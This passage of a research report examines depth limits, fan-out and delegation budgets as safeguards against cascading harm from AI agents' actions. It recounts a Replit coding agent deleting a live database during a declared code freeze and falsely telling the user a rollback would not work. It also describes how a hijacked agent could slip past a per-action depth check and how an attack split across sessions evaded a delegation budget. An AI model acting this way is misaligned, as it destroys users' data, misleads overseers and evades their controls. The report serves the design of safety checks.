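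Another of their tests is directly relevant to forecasting the effects of an agent's action. Starting from one shared history, they simulated a company pursuing rapid growth, one cutting costs and a control. They checked whether each model's prediction was closest to the outcome of the actions it had been given. Two models that predicted directly from the raw history did worse than a reference forecaster that had no information about the different actions, even though their overall scores were respectable. Only the full version of the specialised model passed both statistical tests, and by a small margin. A model can score well by continuing existing trends, but such a forecast wouldn't help the retailer predict the effect of the rename.

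### Accurate forecasts that agents misuse

Better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clone of the environment in which to try actions, which removed almost all forecast error. They tested nine models that process images and text on navigation, robot manipulation and two grid puzzles. With the clone available, average success fell for six models, rose by one or two percentage points for two, and stayed the same for one.

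GPT-5 used the clone in 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost all of them, and its success rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulation's results.

Qian and colleagues compared success with the number of simulations an agent ran, not with how far ahead each one went. Agents succeeded less often when they ran more simulations, though this may be partly because they try more options on harder tasks. The results support a depth check in which ordinary code compares the predicted depth with the limit, so the agent doesn't have to interpret the forecast. But the agent must still do some interpretation if the check returns the predicted chain and asks for a safer version of the action.

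### Chains of events written by a model

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, came closer to forecasting a cascade through society. Their system starts with a language model's advice to a user. A model lists events that could follow if the user acted on it, then events that could follow from those, and so on in a breadth-first search. Each event has a likelihood, a severity and a rough time frame. The search stops at a set depth or when every event at the current level is unlikely. The model then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The model that gave the advice uses these descriptions to revise it.

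GPT-4o usually rated the revised advice above answers from other methods. On 100 prompts about indirect harm, the system was also more than 20% better than the alternatives at identifying harmful requests. These tests measure whether imagining consequences makes answers more cautious, not whether the imagined events would happen. The researchers did not report accuracy at each depth, and they acknowledge that the system does not model uncertainty in how one event leads to the next.

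Their one comparison with history is weak evidence. The system predicted an investigation and public anger when given a description of the Volkswagen emissions scandal with names and dates removed, but a model trained on years of news about the scandal could still have recognised it.

Their error analysis is more informative for a depth limit. Of the errors they catalogued in the event chains, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, in which the model linked events that did not follow from each other, and only 1.4% were factual errors. Depth is measured in causal links, so one false link can lengthen a predicted cascade and a missing one can cut it short.

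A long chain of likely events can be unlikely as a whole, because each event's likelihood depends on the events before it. If five events each have an 80% chance given the last, the chance that all five happen is 33%. The number of possible chains also grows with each step. If each event has five possible consequences, there are 125 events to consider at depth 3 and 15,625 at depth 6, so Sun and colleagues suggest dropping unlikely branches early. This saves time, but it can discard a branch before anyone sees that it leads to a rare and severe outcome.

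### People, firms and other agents respond

Software usually responds to the same input in the same way until someone changes it, but people and firms adjust. The supplier might accept one strange cancellation, call after the second and demand a deposit after the third. A model trained on earlier cancellations by staff who explained their reasons might predict none of these reactions. The supplier's response also depends on information the retailer does not have, such as how many other customers want the slot.

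Other AI agents make forecasting harder still, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight and change its responses. Testing each agent separately may not be enough. *The Horizon Gap* cites an argument that some misalignment arises from the interaction between agents, not from any single agent's objective. The cancelled order is an example, since the coding agent and the restocking agent could each pass their own tests.

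Forecasts can also change the outcomes they describe. If the check predicts that billing will fail, programmers may update billing before the rename and prevent the failure. If the retailer warns other shops that the supplier may run short, those shops may all order early and cause the shortage.

This makes it hard to judge a depth check by its own records. A successful warning looks like a false alarm unless someone records that the programmers intervened. Blocked actions have no observed outcome, so the records mostly cover actions the check allowed. The company can fill part of this gap by running some blocked actions in a sandbox, or by letting a random sample of them go ahead where the possible harm is small and easy to reverse. Neither method would show how the supplier would have responded to a cancellation that was never sent.

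### Outcomes that vary from one run to the next

Some uncertainty would remain even with complete information about the starting point. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to measure how much by predicting how many times other users would repost a link on Twitter, using only information available before the first post. Their data covered 852 million posts by about 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

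The measure of success was *R²*, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Information about the content of a post gave an *R²* below 0.05, while basic information about the user gave almost 0.2. Adding the user's past average number of reposts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the smaller set of posts with complete data. Predictions from that past average alone were almost as good as predictions from all the information combined.

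More data or a better method might raise these figures, so Martin and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they controlled everything. In a network of seven million users, each person who received a post passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They simulated eight billion cascades, repeating each starting condition 1,000 times, and calculated the best possible *R²* for someone who knew the starting user and exactly how contagious the post was.

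The limit on *R²* was about 0.93 when all posts were equally contagious. It fell to 0.60 when contagiousness varied by 15% between posts, probably because the more contagious posts produced larger and more variable cascades. Imperfect knowledge also lowered the limit. In one setting with equally contagious posts, raising the error in estimated contagiousness from 20% to 30% reduced *R²* from 0.8 to below 0.6.

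An earlier simulation by Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, had a broadly similar result. Each simulated person chose between two options, and their neighbours could influence the choice. Information available in advance explained between 32% and 46% of the variation in cascade size, depending on the shape of the network.

These studies concern the number of people affected, not the number of steps, and the simulations simplify how people share things. *R²* is also sensitive to a few very large cascades. The results apply most directly to agents that publish posts or send messages that others may forward. Cascades through software dependencies are probably more predictable than cascades of reposts, at least until they reach people, because software dependencies are more regular.

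Forecasts improve considerably once a cascade is under way, because cascades that grow large early tend to keep growing. Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts of this kind because they wanted to know what one can predict in advance, and a check run before an action can't use early observations either. A company can still use them to decide when to start undoing a change.

### When distant effects are easier to predict

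Forecasts do not always get worse with distance. In a damped system (*g* below 1), disturbances shrink as they travel. If the warehouse keeps two weeks of stock, one cancelled order may make no difference to customers, and the restocking agent can make up the shortfall after the next correct report. In one of the *SmallWorlds* tests, prediction errors fell over time, probably because a spinning object eventually stopped and its position was then easy to predict.

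A total can also be predictable when its parts are not. An earlier study of Twitter that Martin and his co-authors discuss explained only 34% of the variation in the size of individual cascades, but 98% when it compared average predicted sizes with average actual sizes. Similarly, the retailer may be unable to predict which customers will complain about a late invoice. But if 1,000 customers each have an independent 5% chance of complaining, it can expect about 50 complaints, and usually between 36 and 64.

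This works only when the separate outcomes do not share a cause. If one customer's complaint goes viral and prompts the others, the total becomes as unpredictable as a single cascade. Detailed measurements help tell the two situations apart. A company that records stock, orders and complaints every day can check whether past disturbances died out or spread, and estimate *g* for each link instead of assuming the worst.

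Predictable totals are less useful for a depth limit than for a limit on total harm. Even if the retailer were almost certain that a price change would cause about 50 complaints at depth 3, a limit of 2 would still block the change. A forecast of the average is also little help in predicting whether one rare chain will reach depth 6.

### Setting the limit by demonstrated skill

These results suggest that the limit should be no deeper than the furthest step at which the forecast has shown skill on held-out cases, which are changes with known outcomes that weren't used to build or adjust the forecasting method. As in the Twitter study, these cases should be more recent than the training cases, because a company's dependencies change.

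The company would score its forecasts separately at each depth and compare them with a simple alternative. Overall accuracy is a poor score because deep effects are rare. If only 2% of changes affect anything at depth 4, a program that always predicts "no effect at depth 4" is right 98% of the time but misses every change that has an effect there. More useful figures are the share of real effects that the forecast misses at each depth and the number of harmless changes it holds back.

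Testing forecasts of rare effects also requires many changes. Suppose the company has 30 held-out changes with effects at depth 4, and the forecast detected the effects in all 30. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. If 2% of changes reach that depth, collecting those 30 cases takes about 1,500 changes. Many companies would therefore have enough evidence to support only a shallow limit, even if their model forecasts well at greater depths.

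The strict version of the rule sets the limit one step shallower, because the check has to detect effects one step past the limit, as with Madapathi's three-step planner. A forecast with demonstrated skill down to depth 3 therefore supports a limit of 2.

The check should also distinguish "unknown" from "no effect". An empty list of dependents may mean that nothing relies on a system or that nobody has recorded what does, which is how hidden channels escape notice. More training may not settle the matter either, given the minimum error of forecasts based only on the graph. For the rename, the check might return the following:

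| System | Depth | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing service | 1 | Affected | It failed in a copy |
| Reporting job | 1 | Affected | Its sales total fell to zero in a copy |
| Program that reads customer names | 1 | No effect | It gave the same output in a copy |
| Invoicing system | 2 | Affected | It received no amounts from billing in a copy |
| Restocking agent | 2 | Unknown | No past case of a report with zero sales on a trading day |
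| Supplier | 3 | Unknown | No access to its systems |

If the software treated "unknown" as "no effect", the deepest effect it predicted would be in the invoicing system at depth 2, and the rename would pass a limit of 2. If it kept the categories separate, it could not rule out an effect at depth 3, so it would hold the rename for a trial or a person's decision. An edit to a private scratch copy could still pass without review, because access rules that stop other systems from reading the copy are evidence of "no effect".

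The software should assign the "unknown" label based on the record of held-out cases, not the model's stated confidence. The event-writing system of Sun and colleagues has to rate every event's likelihood as low, medium or high, even at depths where nobody has tested its forecasts.

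## How much harm a depth limit rules out

Even if every forecast were correct, a depth limit would limit only how far effects can travel. How many systems are affected, and how badly, would still depend on what happens at each step. A branching process, a simple model from probability theory, shows how the number of affected systems grows with depth.

In this model, each affected system affects a random number of others, *m* on average, and each of those does the same. The value of *m* depends on both fan-out and fragility. If 20 programs rely on a typical system and each has a 2% chance of failing when that system does, *m* is 0.4. If the chance is 7.5%, *m* is 1.5. The expected number of affected systems within *d* steps, counting the first system, is

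*1 + m + m² + … + m^d = (m^(d+1) − 1)/(m − 1)*

or *d* + 1 when *m* is 1.

| *m* | Within 2 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 10 steps | With no limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 20.8 | 171 | Infinite |

A depth limit of 2 prevents little when *m* is 0.4, because only about 6% of the expected total lies more than two steps out. When *m* is 1.5, almost all of the total lies beyond that limit.

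However, a depth limit holds back the whole action rather than cutting its cascade short after two steps. The next table shows the effect of a limit of 2 with perfect forecasts, assuming the number of systems each system affects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events.

| *m* | Average total without the limit | Actions held back | Average total among allowed actions |
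|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5% | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 31% | 1.72 |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 64% | 1.62 |

A perfectly informed limit would therefore keep cascades small at any of these values, but at 1.5 it would stop almost two-thirds of the agent's work. About nine in ten of the cascades it stopped at 1.5 would have continued forever in a network of unlimited size, so in a real company a single missed forecast could affect a large share of its systems.

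### The threshold at *m* = 1

When *m* is below 1, each step affects fewer systems on average than the one before, and the expected total is 1/(1 − *m*), which is 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99. When *m* is above 1, the average number affected grows with every step until the cascade runs out of systems to affect.

Close to the threshold, cascade sizes have a heavy tail, so very large cascades are rare but much more common than the typical size would suggest. If *m* is exactly 1 and the counts are Poisson, the chance that a cascade affects at least *n* systems is about 0.8/√*n*, which is 8% for 100 systems and 0.8% for 10,000. If *m* is 0.4, the chance of reaching even 100 systems is below one in a trillion.

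Small reductions in *m* near the threshold can therefore prevent many large cascades. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) simulated failures in a model of the Polish power grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. After the initial failures, each subsequent failure led to an average of 0.92 more. Doubling the capacity of the ten lines that contributed most to the spread lowered this rate to 0.79 and reduced the chance of a cascade with 50 or more failures by 94%. Small cascades remained about as common as before.

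That improvement did not require forecasting any particular cascade. A company could similarly lower its *m* by making its most fragile programs tolerate missing data. This would also reduce the harm from actions that a depth check wrongly allows.

### Shallow cascades with high fan-out

A depth limit alone puts no bound on the number of affected systems, because one system may affect any number of others directly. If each system can affect at most *b* others, a cascade of depth *d* can include at most

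*(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)*

systems. With *b* = 10 and *d* = 3, the maximum is 1,111. With *b* = 2, a cascade can go three times as deep, to depth 9, and still include only 1,023. Meta's credential vault, with its 14,084 callers, would exceed both totals at depth 1.

To keep every cascade below 100 systems, the company could allow a fan-out of 4 at depth 3, or 9 at depth 2. But software that checks the fan-out of every system in a chain already has a list of those systems, so it could count them. The formula is more useful as a design rule, for example for deciding how many programs may rely directly on one service.

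An average *m* can also hide the systems that matter most. In a six-station example that Hines and colleagues use to explain their method, the failure of one of the nine lines leads to 3.78 further failures on average, while the figure for the other eight ranges from 0.24 to 0.99. An agent working on that line would pose a much greater risk than the average suggests.

The number of affected systems also doesn't measure harm. Suppose *m* is 0.4, but each affected system causes three times as much harm as the one before it in the chain. The number of affected systems then shrinks by 60% per step, while expected harm grows by 20% (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). The rename follows this pattern on one branch, where a wrong number in a report does almost no harm and the lost delivery does a great deal.

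### A deleted database and a corrected spelling

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which builds and hosts apps from users' instructions, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records on executives and almost as many company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes.

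The deleted records were at depth 0 and the app that used them was at depth 1. Neither account mentions failures further out, so a limit of 1 would have allowed the deletion. A dependency trace might even have put the depth at 0, because SaaStr had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. A map with two separate databases would have shown the agent working on a test copy.

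The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. A check on reversibility should therefore rely on tested backups, not on the agent's description of them. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode. These measures reduce the blast radius or make recovery easier, and none depends on the number of causal steps.

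A deep cascade can also be harmless. Suppose the retailer's agent corrects a misspelt product name in the catalogue. The correction passes to the search index, then the product pages, then the saved copies of those pages and finally a monthly archive. If the check counts every changed output, the cascade has a depth of 4, and a limit of 2 would hold it back even though every effect is an improvement.

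### Propagation rates in real power outages

Power companies have recorded cascades for long enough to test the branching model against real failures. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. It counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if at least an hour had passed since the last one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation, which corresponds roughly to one more causal step.

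This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended after the first generation. On average, each outage led to 0.28 further outages. The table compares the number of recorded outages with the number that a constant rate of 0.28 would produce from the same start.

| Steps after the first generation | Recorded outages | Expected at a constant rate of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,911 | 7,911 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 2,215 |
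| 2 | 497 | 620 |
| 3 | 272 | 174 |
| 4 | 170 | 49 |
| 5 | 114 | 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.02 |

The rate rose from 0.17 at the first step to 0.63 at the fourth. If it had been constant, about 8% of the follow-on outages would have been more than two steps out, but in the records 39% were. A company that estimated *m* from first steps alone would badly underestimate its deep cascades.

The rise occurs partly because operators design grids to withstand any single failure, so the first outage seldom spreads, but later ones hit a weakened network. Weather probably contributes too, because cascades that start in a storm are more likely to continue and so make up a larger share of long cascades.

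*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) fitted a curve to the number of generations in the same cascades, in which the chance of exactly *k* generations is roughly proportional to 1/*k*³. By this fit, 96.7% of cascades have at most three generations (a depth of 2 or less), and 0.5% have ten or more. During storms, the share with ten or more rises to 3.7%. The fit also implies that a cascade has a 17% chance of continuing after its first generation and about an 80% chance after its ninth.

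A depth limit can be useful as a warning. Few cascades pass depth 2, but those that do are much more likely to continue, so a predicted depth of 3 is a reason for concern even if the effect at that depth is minor.

A company would need its own figures, since software may behave differently from power lines. Dobson estimates that it takes about 1,000 cascades to determine the chance of a very long one to within a factor of 1.5. This utility records that many in about two years. The generations also only approximate cause and effect. Dobson and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the outages after the first in each cascade were unrelated failures that happened around the same time.

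The estimate of *m* also depends on which effects the company counts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found that counting only one type of outage makes a power system look further from the threshold than it is. Suppose each broken service breaks 0.5 other services and causes 0.4 wrong decisions by agents, while each wrong decision breaks 0.4 services and causes 0.5 more wrong decisions. If one service broke, a company that tracked only services breaking other services would expect a total of two broken services, including the first. If it also tracked wrong decisions, it would expect a total of ten effects.

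### Failures that jump across the map

Failures often spread by routes that a map of physical connections doesn't show. In the utility's records, the next generation was the same line failing again in 23% of cases and a neighbouring line in 17%. The other 60% involved lines further away, and half of all successive generations were more than 100 miles apart along the network.

When one power line drops out, electricity redistributes itself over the whole grid, and the extra current may overload a line several connections away. On a map of the wires, that single causal step looks like several. A cascade can also go through many steps while staying close to where it began. In the Western US blackout of 10 August 1996, the first 18 line failures were all within four stations of the first, so a limit on distance would have missed most of the cascade's growth.

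Hines and colleagues therefore built a map, which they call an influence graph, from the failures themselves. They simulated the loss of every pair of lines or transformers in the Polish model, about 4.2 million pairs, and found that 3,170 of them caused further failures. They grouped the failures into generations and estimated, for each component, how many failures tend to follow when it fails and which components are likely to fail next. If two lines failed together and three more followed, they credited each of the two with 1.5 failures.

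Cascades in the influence graph spread from neighbour to neighbour, so counting steps makes sense again. Simulated cascades on the graph closely matched the originals in size, except for the very longest. A company could build a similar graph from trial runs and past incidents, but it would include only those hidden channels that had already caused a failure in the data.

### Failures that need more than one cause

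In both the branching model and the breadth-first search, one failed system is enough to affect the next. In Duncan Watts's 2002 model, a node changes state only when the share of its neighbours that have changed reaches a threshold. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts called a node "vulnerable" if one changed neighbour is enough to change it and "stable" if it needs more.

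Suppose the retailer has three copies of its orders database and needs two to handle the load. An agent that takes one copy offline for maintenance affects nothing else, so its action has depth 0. If a second agent then takes another copy offline, billing fails, invoices stop and the cascade begins. These identical actions would each look harmless if the check assumed that all other copies were running. The check therefore has to use the current state of the systems and evaluate simultaneous requests together.

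Thresholds also change the effect of having many connections. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), cascades through a whole network become possible in Watts's model when the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of neighbours. With five neighbours each, that is 20%, the point at which one changed neighbour is enough to change a node. If the threshold stays the same, adding neighbours reduces the influence of each one, whereas in ordinary contagion extra connections make spreading easier. A service with ten interchangeable suppliers may therefore be one of the safest in the company, even though it has many incoming routes on a dependency graph.

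Cascades can spread through a whole network even where the exact condition predicts they won't. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports this in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes. The theory behind the condition covers only clusters of vulnerable nodes, but in a finite network several failures can together make a stable node fail.

### Two networks that rely on each other

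Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models such a pair as two random networks in which each node has one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and it is connected to the main cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners, which can cut other nodes off from the second network's main cluster. Those nodes then fail and disable their own partners in the first network, and so on.

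The formulas give a sudden collapse when nodes have an average of four links each. If the initial failure removes just under 38.6% of the nodes, about 31% of all nodes still work at the end. If it removes slightly more, essentially none do. A single network with the same average keeps a main cluster, which shrinks gradually, until 75% of its nodes are gone.

The cascade has the most stages close to the tipping point. Beyond it, the number of stages falls in proportion to 1/√*x*, where *x* is how far the initial failure exceeds the critical size. A failure four times as far past the tipping point therefore destroys both networks in about half as many stages. A depth limit would rank these two failures in the wrong order, because the larger one ends sooner. The model is highly simplified, but mutual reliance is common in software too. For instance, engineers may need a login service to repair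 the servers it runs on.

### Useful changes and urgent repairs

A depth limit can also block actions whose distant effects are good. A security patch to a shared library may protect programs four steps away, and a rule that counts every effect would block it just as it would a harmful change of the same depth.

The check has to judge whether each predicted change is harmful, which is harder than predicting that something will change. Counting only failures would give a patch that breaks nothing a depth of 0, but it would miss the cancelled order, since the restocking agent does not fail.

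A depth limit can also prolong harm by blocking a repair. During the AWS outage, restoring DynamoDB's DNS record affected the same chain of systems as losing it had, down to depth 6. If an agent had proposed the repair, a limit of 2 would have blocked it while the outage spread. This is likely to happen often with shared systems, because a repair usually affects other systems through the same dependencies as the fault.

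Delaying a patch for review, even briefly, can cost more than it saves. Suppose an unpatched library carries a 2% monthly risk of a break-in that would cost $100,000, or about $67 a day in expected losses. The patch has a 1% chance of breaking the checkout page, which would cost $20,000, so its expected loss is $200. A review that caught every fault would be worthwhile only if it took less than three days.

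The check should therefore compare an action with a stated alternative. If *H(a)* is the expected harm after action *a* and *H(0)* the expected harm without it, the relevant quantity is

*H(a) − H(0)*

The harm an action adds, compared with not taking it, is negative for the DNS repair and positive for the rename. "Not taking it" needs a precise meaning, such as "the agent stops now and an engineer takes over in an hour". Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave billing with half its data, so letting the agent finish may be the safest alternative. Research on impact measures covers this choice of baseline in more detail.

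### Combining depth with other tests

These weaknesses are reasons to use depth as one test among several. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed. It always blocks some actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The paper presents the gate as a design pattern and does not measure how much harm it prevents. A depth check could be another input to such a gate.

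| Action | Depth | Can the company reverse it? | Compared with no action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the column | 3 | Not once the supplier gives away the slot | Worse | Hold |
| Delete the live database | 1 | Only with a working backup | Much worse | Block |
| Correct the spelling | 4 | Yes | Slightly better | Allow |
| Restore the DNS record | 6 | Yes | Much better | Allow and alert engineers |
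| Publish a test package | 1 | Not once outside systems have run it | Worse | Block |

A depth limit of 2 would, on its own, give the wrong result for four of these five actions. Measuring fan-out would help with the package, which ran on 15 outside systems, but the database deletion requires a test of severity or reversibility.

Each extra test also produces false alarms. If four tests each wrongly hold back 5% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, requiring an action to pass all four will hold back about 19% of them. Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. The company could limit this by letting easily reversible, low-damage actions pass whatever their depth, and applying the depth test only to actions whose distant effects would be damaging or hard to undo.

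## Counting and enforcing depth while an agent runs

Forecasts can be wrong, so a company may also want to count the steps of a cascade as they happen and stop it at a fixed depth. Several widely used platforms already do something similar, mostly to stop endless loops.

### Four limits already in use

Data crosses the internet in packets, which pass through routers. Deering and Hinden (2017), in *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*, define a router as a device that forwards packets not addressed to itself. If two routers each treat the other as the next stop, a packet could circle between them forever. Every packet therefore carries a hop limit, an 8-bit number with a maximum of 255. Each device that forwards the packet lowers the number by one and discards the packet if the number reaches zero. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) records that the 1998 wording of this rule did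 not cover packets that arrive with the number already at zero.

SQL Server, a Microsoft database, tracks how deeply triggers nest. A trigger is code that runs automatically when data changes. For example, deleting an order may set off a trigger that deletes the order's lines, and that deletion may set off another trigger that saves copies of them. According to Microsoft's *Create Nested Triggers*, triggers can nest up to 32 levels. A loop of triggers that exceeds this limit fails, and because triggers run inside a transaction, a failure at any level cancels every change in the chain. Microsoft's *TRIGGER_NESTLEVEL (Transact-SQL)* describes a function that returns the current depth, so a programmer can make a trigger stop earlier.

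Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' code on demand, counts how many times one original event has invoked a function. A function might take a message from a queue and mistakenly write its result back to the same queue, which invokes the function again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that after about 16 invocations in one chain, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the customer. The count travels with the event in a tracing header that AWS calls "lineage". AWS (2026) announced in August that the feature now covers all its commercial regions.

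GitHub, the code host, has a stricter rule and doesn't count depth. Its workflows are scripts that run automatically after an event in a repository, such as the arrival of new code. A workflow can act on the repository using a credential called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* says that most events a workflow causes with this token start no further workflow. The exceptions are two kinds of event whose purpose is to start workflows. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), any workflows triggered by this don't run until a person approves them.

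| Platform | What it counts | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet packets | Devices that forward the packet | At most 255 | The device discards the packet |
| SQL Server | Triggers set off by other triggers | 32 | The database cancels the whole chain of changes |
| AWS Lambda | Invocations of a function in one chain | About 16 | Lambda blocks the next invocation and notifies the customer |
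| GitHub | Nothing, since the token itself marks the event | One workflow, with exceptions | No new workflow starts, or it waits for approval |

These limits show that counting is practical on very large systems. They are weaker evidence for a limit of two or three steps, because the three numerical limits are far above the depth of ordinary work. About 99% of the request traces from Meta, for instance, had five steps or fewer. Even high limits can stop legitimate work. A Lambda function that processes a long list by sending itself one page at a time would stop after about 16 pages, so AWS lets customers turn detection off for functions that loop on purpose.

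### A counter on every request

A company could give its own systems a general version of this mechanism. Every request would carry an origin identifier, which names the action that started the chain, and a depth. Each system that receives a request would run the following steps, where `L` is the limit:

```
handle(request, L):
    if request.depth > L: refuse, and report request.origin
    do the work
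    for each new request r that the work produces:
        r.origin = request.origin
        r.depth = request.depth + 1
        send r
```

Suppose the retailer's systems passed every change on by direct message. The rename would reach the database with depth 0. The message to the reporting job would carry depth 1, the message to the restocking agent depth 2, and the cancellation sent to the supplier depth 3. If the limit were 2, a gateway in front of the supplier would block the cancellation, and the warehouse order would remain in place.

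The counter needs no dependency graph, so it covers even unrecorded links, provided they carry requests. It also stops loops, because the depth rises on every round. But it acts only after the earlier effects have happened. By the time the gateway refused the cancellation, billing would already have stopped and the report would be wrong. Of the four platforms, only SQL Server reverses the earlier steps.

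Each branch of a cascade carries its own copy of the depth counter, so the counter doesn't limit fan-out. An action that sends 14,084 requests at depth 1 would pass. But the requests share an origin identifier, so a central service could count them and apply a separate limit to the total.

### Where the count is lost

The counter would not work in the actual rename, because the nightly reporting job receives no message from the database. The job would start a new chain at depth 0, and the cancellation would reach the supplier at depth 2, within the limit. The counter would also miss billing's failure, because billing sends its own request for `qty` and receives an error in reply.

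| Handoff | Why the count disappears | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | The reader receives the data but not the request that wrote it | Store the origin and depth with the data |
| Scheduled job | A clock starts the job | Use the greatest depth among the job's inputs |
| Email | Nothing links the message to the recipient's next request | Put the origin identifier in the message and ask for it in any request that follows |
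| Human relay | A person reads a result and types a new request | Add a field for the origin identifier to the request form |
| Outside service | The service may ignore or remove the counter | Apply the limit before the request leaves the company |

The platforms' documentation describes similar gaps. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, and it loses the count if a function uses an old version of AWS's programming library. In SQL Server, a call from a trigger to managed code (code written in a language other than the database's own) counts as one level, however many calls that code makes. On GitHub, a workflow can avoid the rule by using a personal access token.

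Storing the depth with the data would handle the rename. The orders table would carry depth 0, the report 1 and the restocking agent's decision 2, so the gateway would again refuse the cancellation. But every program that reads the table would inherit its depth label, including one that uses only customer names. Depth can also build up when nothing is wrong. If the restocking agent records its orders in a table that the next night's report reads, the depth rises by three a day and passes 16 within a week. The company would need a rule for removing labels, for example once someone has checked the report against the correct totals.

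A system that enforces a depth limit would also need a rule for requests that arrive without a depth count. Treating them as depth 0 resets a cascade's count every time the count is lost, while refusing them would block most requests from people and timers. A compromise is to give each entry point a starting depth, so that requests from a nightly job, for example, begin at 1 instead of 0.

### Delegation chains

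An agent can pass part of its task to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third. The number of handoffs is the delegation depth, which can differ greatly from the cascade depth.

| Case | Delegation depth | Cascade depth |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent renames the column itself | 0 | 3 |
| It delegates the rename to a second agent, which delegates it to a third | 2 | 3 |
| The third agent edits only a private scratch copy | 2 | 0 |

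Delegation depth is easier to enforce, because the software that creates each new agent can record the handoff. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that does this and also reduces the authority each agent can receive. The company's infrastructure holds and signs the record, so an agent cannot reset its own count by writing different text. Each session starts with ceilings on delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost.

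An agent's scope lists the resources, types of action and classes of data that it may use. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives only what appears both in the first agent's scope and in the scope defined for its own role. Each resource *r* also has a harm score between 0 and 1, *blast(r)*. The resources that the agent at position *i* in the chain can still reach are

*{ r in the scope of i : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i) }*

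where *used(i)* is the budget that the chain has already spent. Muruaga proves that this set never grows from one agent to the next. The scope can only shrink, the ceiling can only fall, and each agent inherits at least the spending of the agent before it. An attacker who takes over the third agent in a chain therefore can't reach anything that was out of reach for the second.

But the set may stay the same size unless the company lowers the ceiling at each handoff. Muruaga suggests multiplying it by 0.7 by default. In the paper's illustrative example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, an outgoing email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and nobody has spent any of the budget, it can reach all four. The second agent, with a ceiling of 0.7, can't reach the email or the database. The fourth, at 0.343, can reach only the calendar entry.

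The proof requires the scores to be consistent but not accurate. The company calculates each resource's score when it deploys the system, as a weighted sum of how many people and systems the resource affects, how hard its changes are to reverse, and how sensitive its data are. If the company gave the orders table a low score because nobody knew about the restocking agent, the proof would still hold, but an agent could rename the column. A dependency trace could improve the estimate of how many systems a resource affects.

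The proof also covers only what the agents in the chain may do themselves. The restocking agent gets no authority from the coding agent; it reads a report and acts with its own permissions, so the coding agent's budget doesn't apply to the cancellation. Delegation limits therefore restrict which agents can start a cascade, but not how far it spreads.

Muruaga checked the implementation in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and all gave the expected result. In separate tests of 23 attack strategies, the system stopped every prohibited outcome except one, in which an attacker split the work between two sessions. The record restarts with each session, so the second half looked like new work. The tests used artificial tasks, and Muruaga reports no data from live deployments.

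### Single actions and whole paths

A rule that checks one action at a time can miss harm that depends on several actions. Suppose an attacker has taken over the retailer's coding agent and wants to cancel the warehouse order. A depth limit of 2 holds back a change to the orders table, because the change would reach the supplier at depth 3. The agent could instead overwrite the finished report, which puts the report at depth 0 and the supplier at depth 2, so the action passes and the order is still cancelled.

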